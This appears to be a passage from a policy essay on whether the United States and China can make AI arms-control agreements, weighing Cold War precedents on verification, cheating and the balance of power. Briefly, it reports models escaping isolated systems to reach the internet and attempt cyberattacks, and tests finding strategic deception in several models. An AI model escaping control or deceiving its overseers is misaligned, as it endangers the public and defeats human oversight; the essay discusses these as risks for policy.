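| Each side can check the other | Yes for missile silos, no for biological weapons | Partly: data centres are visible, but their work is not |
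| Governments own the technology | Yes, apart from civil nuclear power | No, but they can restrain companies |
| Limits cost businesses little | Mostly | No |

#### Felt danger

McGuire thinks Chinese leaders are sceptical of arms control partly because they never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. But China had a nuclear scare in 1969, when Soviet officials hinted at a strike on its nuclear sites and much of the Chinese leadership left Beijing. The scare pushed Mao towards Washington but led to no arms agreement with Moscow, so fear of a nuclear rival evidently does not always make a government want to negotiate with it.

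No single AI event has frightened American and Chinese leaders at the same time, as the Cuban missile crisis frightened American and Soviet leaders. AI has mainly alarmed the people who build it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib describe unreleased American models that broke out of the isolated systems where companies kept them, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then called for slower development. The *Foreign Affairs* essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026) reports that in July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models and found biological and chemical risks in most of them and signs of strategic deception in several.

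#### Mutual vulnerability

Some researchers think AI could produce its own version of nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction". If one country came close to AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centres. Each government would expect this and so would not try to dominate. In *A Cold War Model for AI* (2025), Hendrycks and Schmidt draw a parallel with the atomic bomb, on which the United States had a monopoly for only four years.

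The Cold War parallel is weakest on timing. A government can wait until after a nuclear attack to retaliate, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeded. It would need to know how close its rival was to succeeding, and a mistake could mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over an ordinary commercial model. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a balance based on threats of sabotage could escalate into open war and concludes that the two countries need a treaty instead.

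The two countries may also be vulnerable to the technology itself. Hinton told his Shanghai audience that no country wants AI to dominate humanity, even though governments are unlikely to cooperate on its offensive uses. Both sides can share this interest even if neither threatens the other, but they must agree that the danger is real. Nobody doubted after 1945 that atomic bombs worked, whereas experts still disagree widely about how fast and how far AI will advance, as Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* notes.

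Both superpowers also wanted to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and American scientists shared information with their Soviet counterparts about technologies for doing so. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* recommends that the two countries similarly discuss how to run safety tests but keep secret their specific techniques for breaking a model's safeguards. This part of the precedent applies well to AI because a government can share a safety method without accepting any limit on its own models.

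#### Checking what the other side does

AI is harder to monitor than missiles but easier than biotechnology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how technology with both civilian and military uses affects arms control. In Daley's account of the paper, the effect depends on whether outsiders can tell the forbidden use from the permitted one and how deeply the technology is built into ordinary industry. Both features make missile silos easy to monitor and biotechnology hard to monitor. An inspector who checks a fermenter may also learn trade secrets.

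Daley applies this to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run above a set amount of computing. A large run needs thousands of advanced chips, a lot of electricity and visible buildings. Chips could also keep cryptographic records that prove how much work they did without revealing what the work was. But the same buildings may serve commercial, intelligence and military projects, and an inspector who examined chip use in detail could learn how fast the other country can mobilise its computing power.

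He thinks these problems reinforce one another. Fear of spying leads a government to restrict inspectors, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI makes this worse because it can extract more secrets from the same data.

Computing power is also only a rough measure of what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get more from the same number of chips, and some models improve when given more time to reason, without a new training run. A monitor would also have to catch a forbidden run before anyone copied the finished model. Daley's agreement would therefore warn each country of what the other was building, a less ambitious goal than capping it.

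#### Companies, speed and cost

Private companies lead AI development in the United States. Kissinger and Allison expected them to give national interests too little weight, but this may be a smaller problem than it looks. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, estimates that about two dozen organisations in the two countries hold the most advanced models, chips and computing power. American governments trying to change trade with China had to deal with tens of thousands of exporters. Washington can also restrain its AI companies. In 2026 the Trump administration kept two powerful models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, off the market for weeks while it assessed their risks.

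Kissinger and Allison also thought AI was advancing too fast for long negotiations. Perry World House considers this obstacle overstated because armed forces take years to adopt new technology, so agreements on military AI would stay relevant. That is reasonable for military uses, but less reassuring about a model that escapes control or helps a terrorist, since neither danger depends on how quickly armed forces adopt AI.

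The commercial cost is harder to avoid. Limits on missile launchers took almost nothing from American consumers, but limits on AI could delay products that companies expect to sell worldwide. Some company leaders nevertheless want slower development. Those who are afraid to slow down alone may welcome a rule that also binds their competitors, but only if it binds the Chinese ones too.

### Will narrow deals be enough?

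The journalist Robert Wright accepts that Washington could make arms control deals with an adversary, but he doubts that this is a good enough model for AI. In NonZero's *The coming US-China rapprochement*, he argues that AI threats cross borders so easily that the two governments will have to coordinate their policies in increasing detail. He thinks they can do this only if their economies, scientists and cultures are deeply engaged with each other. Such engagement brings what he calls "organic transparency", which informally supplements what the two sides reveal under formal agreements.

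The Soviet biological weapons programme gives this idea some support. Vladimir Pasechnik, the scientist who exposed the programme's size, defected in 1989 during a trip to France. A government whose scientists travel abroad will find such secrets harder to keep. But Pasechnik defected 17 years after Moscow signed the treaty banning these weapons, and a secret AI project could employ people who are not allowed to travel. The links that Wright values also help spies and companies that copy American models, which is one reason both governments are restricting those links.

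McGuire draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. The superpowers never helped each other's weapons programmes, so he wants Washington to close every loophole in its chip controls while it talks to Beijing about safety. In the spring of 2026, he estimated that China was about eight months behind the United States. He thinks tighter controls could extend that gap to 18 or 24 months, and that Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it.

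History gives McGuire's plan mixed support. Soviet negotiators tried to limit missile defences once they saw how advanced American technology was. But Stalin responded to an American monopoly by building his own bomb, and Moscow delayed talks on missiles until it was nearly equal. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues from the nuclear record that Beijing will not negotiate seriously about controls until it has comparable AI.

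In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall proposes a "competition floor". The United States would compete without restraint and tighten its export controls above that floor, while the two governments would coordinate below it only on the use of AI as a weapon and on AI that escapes human control.

Fear of China can lead people to favour a treaty. Wright describes the reasoning of Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known as a China hawk. Harris wants Washington to test powerful models carefully before companies release them, but expects Beijing to use the delay to catch up. He sees only two ways to prevent this: a treaty that both sides can verify and enforce, or covert action, short of open war, to damage China's AI industry. He thinks verification would be very hard but still takes the treaty seriously.

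How much engagement the two countries need depends on what they want to agree on. The US–Soviet hotline worked with almost no trade or contact between ordinary citizens, so an AI incident channel can probably work without closer relations. Limits on AI training would need much more openness. Moscow accepted inspectors at its missile bases only when Gorbachev was already opening up the country. This supports Wright's view for the more ambitious agreements.

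### Would Beijing cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the bluntest case against any agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American research institute. They argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They expect American courts to make American companies obey the rules, while the Chinese Communist Party makes sure that Chinese companies do not. They say Germany did the same after the First World War, and that the Soviet Union had an extremely poor record of keeping arms agreements. They also think verification is nearly impossible, because the same model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email with no change that an inspector could see.

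Soviet compliance with arms control agreements varied with how easily others could check it. Moscow broke the ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, on an enormous scale. It also built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty on missile defences. American satellites found the radar, and Soviet leaders eventually admitted it was illegal. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had inspectors, the two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet. This record is a good reason to refuse promises that nobody can check, but it does not show that every agreement fails.

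Some agreements also carry little risk if one side cheats. A government that hides an accident can make an incident channel useless, but the other side has given up nothing by setting it up. A limit on training is much riskier, because a government that cheated could gain a decisive lead while its rival kept to the limit.

Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny China advanced chips and other inputs, but their own examples show that this is difficult too. Smugglers allegedly disguised where restricted servers were going, and at least 11 Chinese organisations tried to use restricted chips through cloud services. Washington would have to track many of the same chips to enforce export controls as it would to verify a treaty. If tracking them is possible with enough effort, as Dodge and Hochberg believe, then verifying limits on their use is harder than tracking them but not hopeless.

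### Would limits keep China behind?

Many Chinese strategists doubt that the Cold War is a precedent worth following. When Beall told a counterpart in Beijing how Washington and Moscow came to coordinate on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis, the counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." McGuire reports that leading Chinese military strategists call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and say the Soviet Union's concessions contributed to its decline. Both accounts come from Americans, but they fit what Beijing has said about nuclear talks.

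China's experience of the Cold War also gives it reason to be suspicious. Several agreements that Americans remember as triumphs of restraint, including the 1963 test ban, were partly aimed at China. To Beijing, they look like deals between two stronger countries to keep a third one weak.

It is less clear that arms control weakened the Soviet Union, since military spending was a heavy burden on its economy and limits on weapons could reduce that burden. Xi himself stresses lost faith and lost Party control when he explains the Soviet collapse. A Chinese leader who accepts that account can make agreements about AI without expecting to lose power as Gorbachev did.

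The worry about being stuck in second place is better founded. Goldstein and Salib expect Beijing to reject any slowdown that leaves it there permanently, so they think Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides. The threat might get Beijing to negotiate, but it could also confirm the suspicion that the agreement is a trap.

Dodge and Hochberg have the opposite worry, that China wants limits to slow the United States while it catches up. Either side could be right, depending on what the agreement limits. If it capped how capable any model could be, American companies would stop at the cap and Chinese companies could catch up. If it limited how fast each country could increase its computing power, the American lead would last. Negotiators would therefore have to decide how much of the gap to preserve, and they would face that question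 about power even if either side's ideology changed.

*Before parity* suggests a rule that could apply to whichever country is ahead: when a new model crossed an agreed threshold, its developers would hold it back while others repaired the weaknesses it could exploit. The United States would accept this now, and China would promise to do the same if one of its models took the lead. Washington could also let important Chinese companies use an American model, under close supervision, to find flaws in their own software. China would gain some protection immediately, but the United States could not test China's promise until it had lost its lead.
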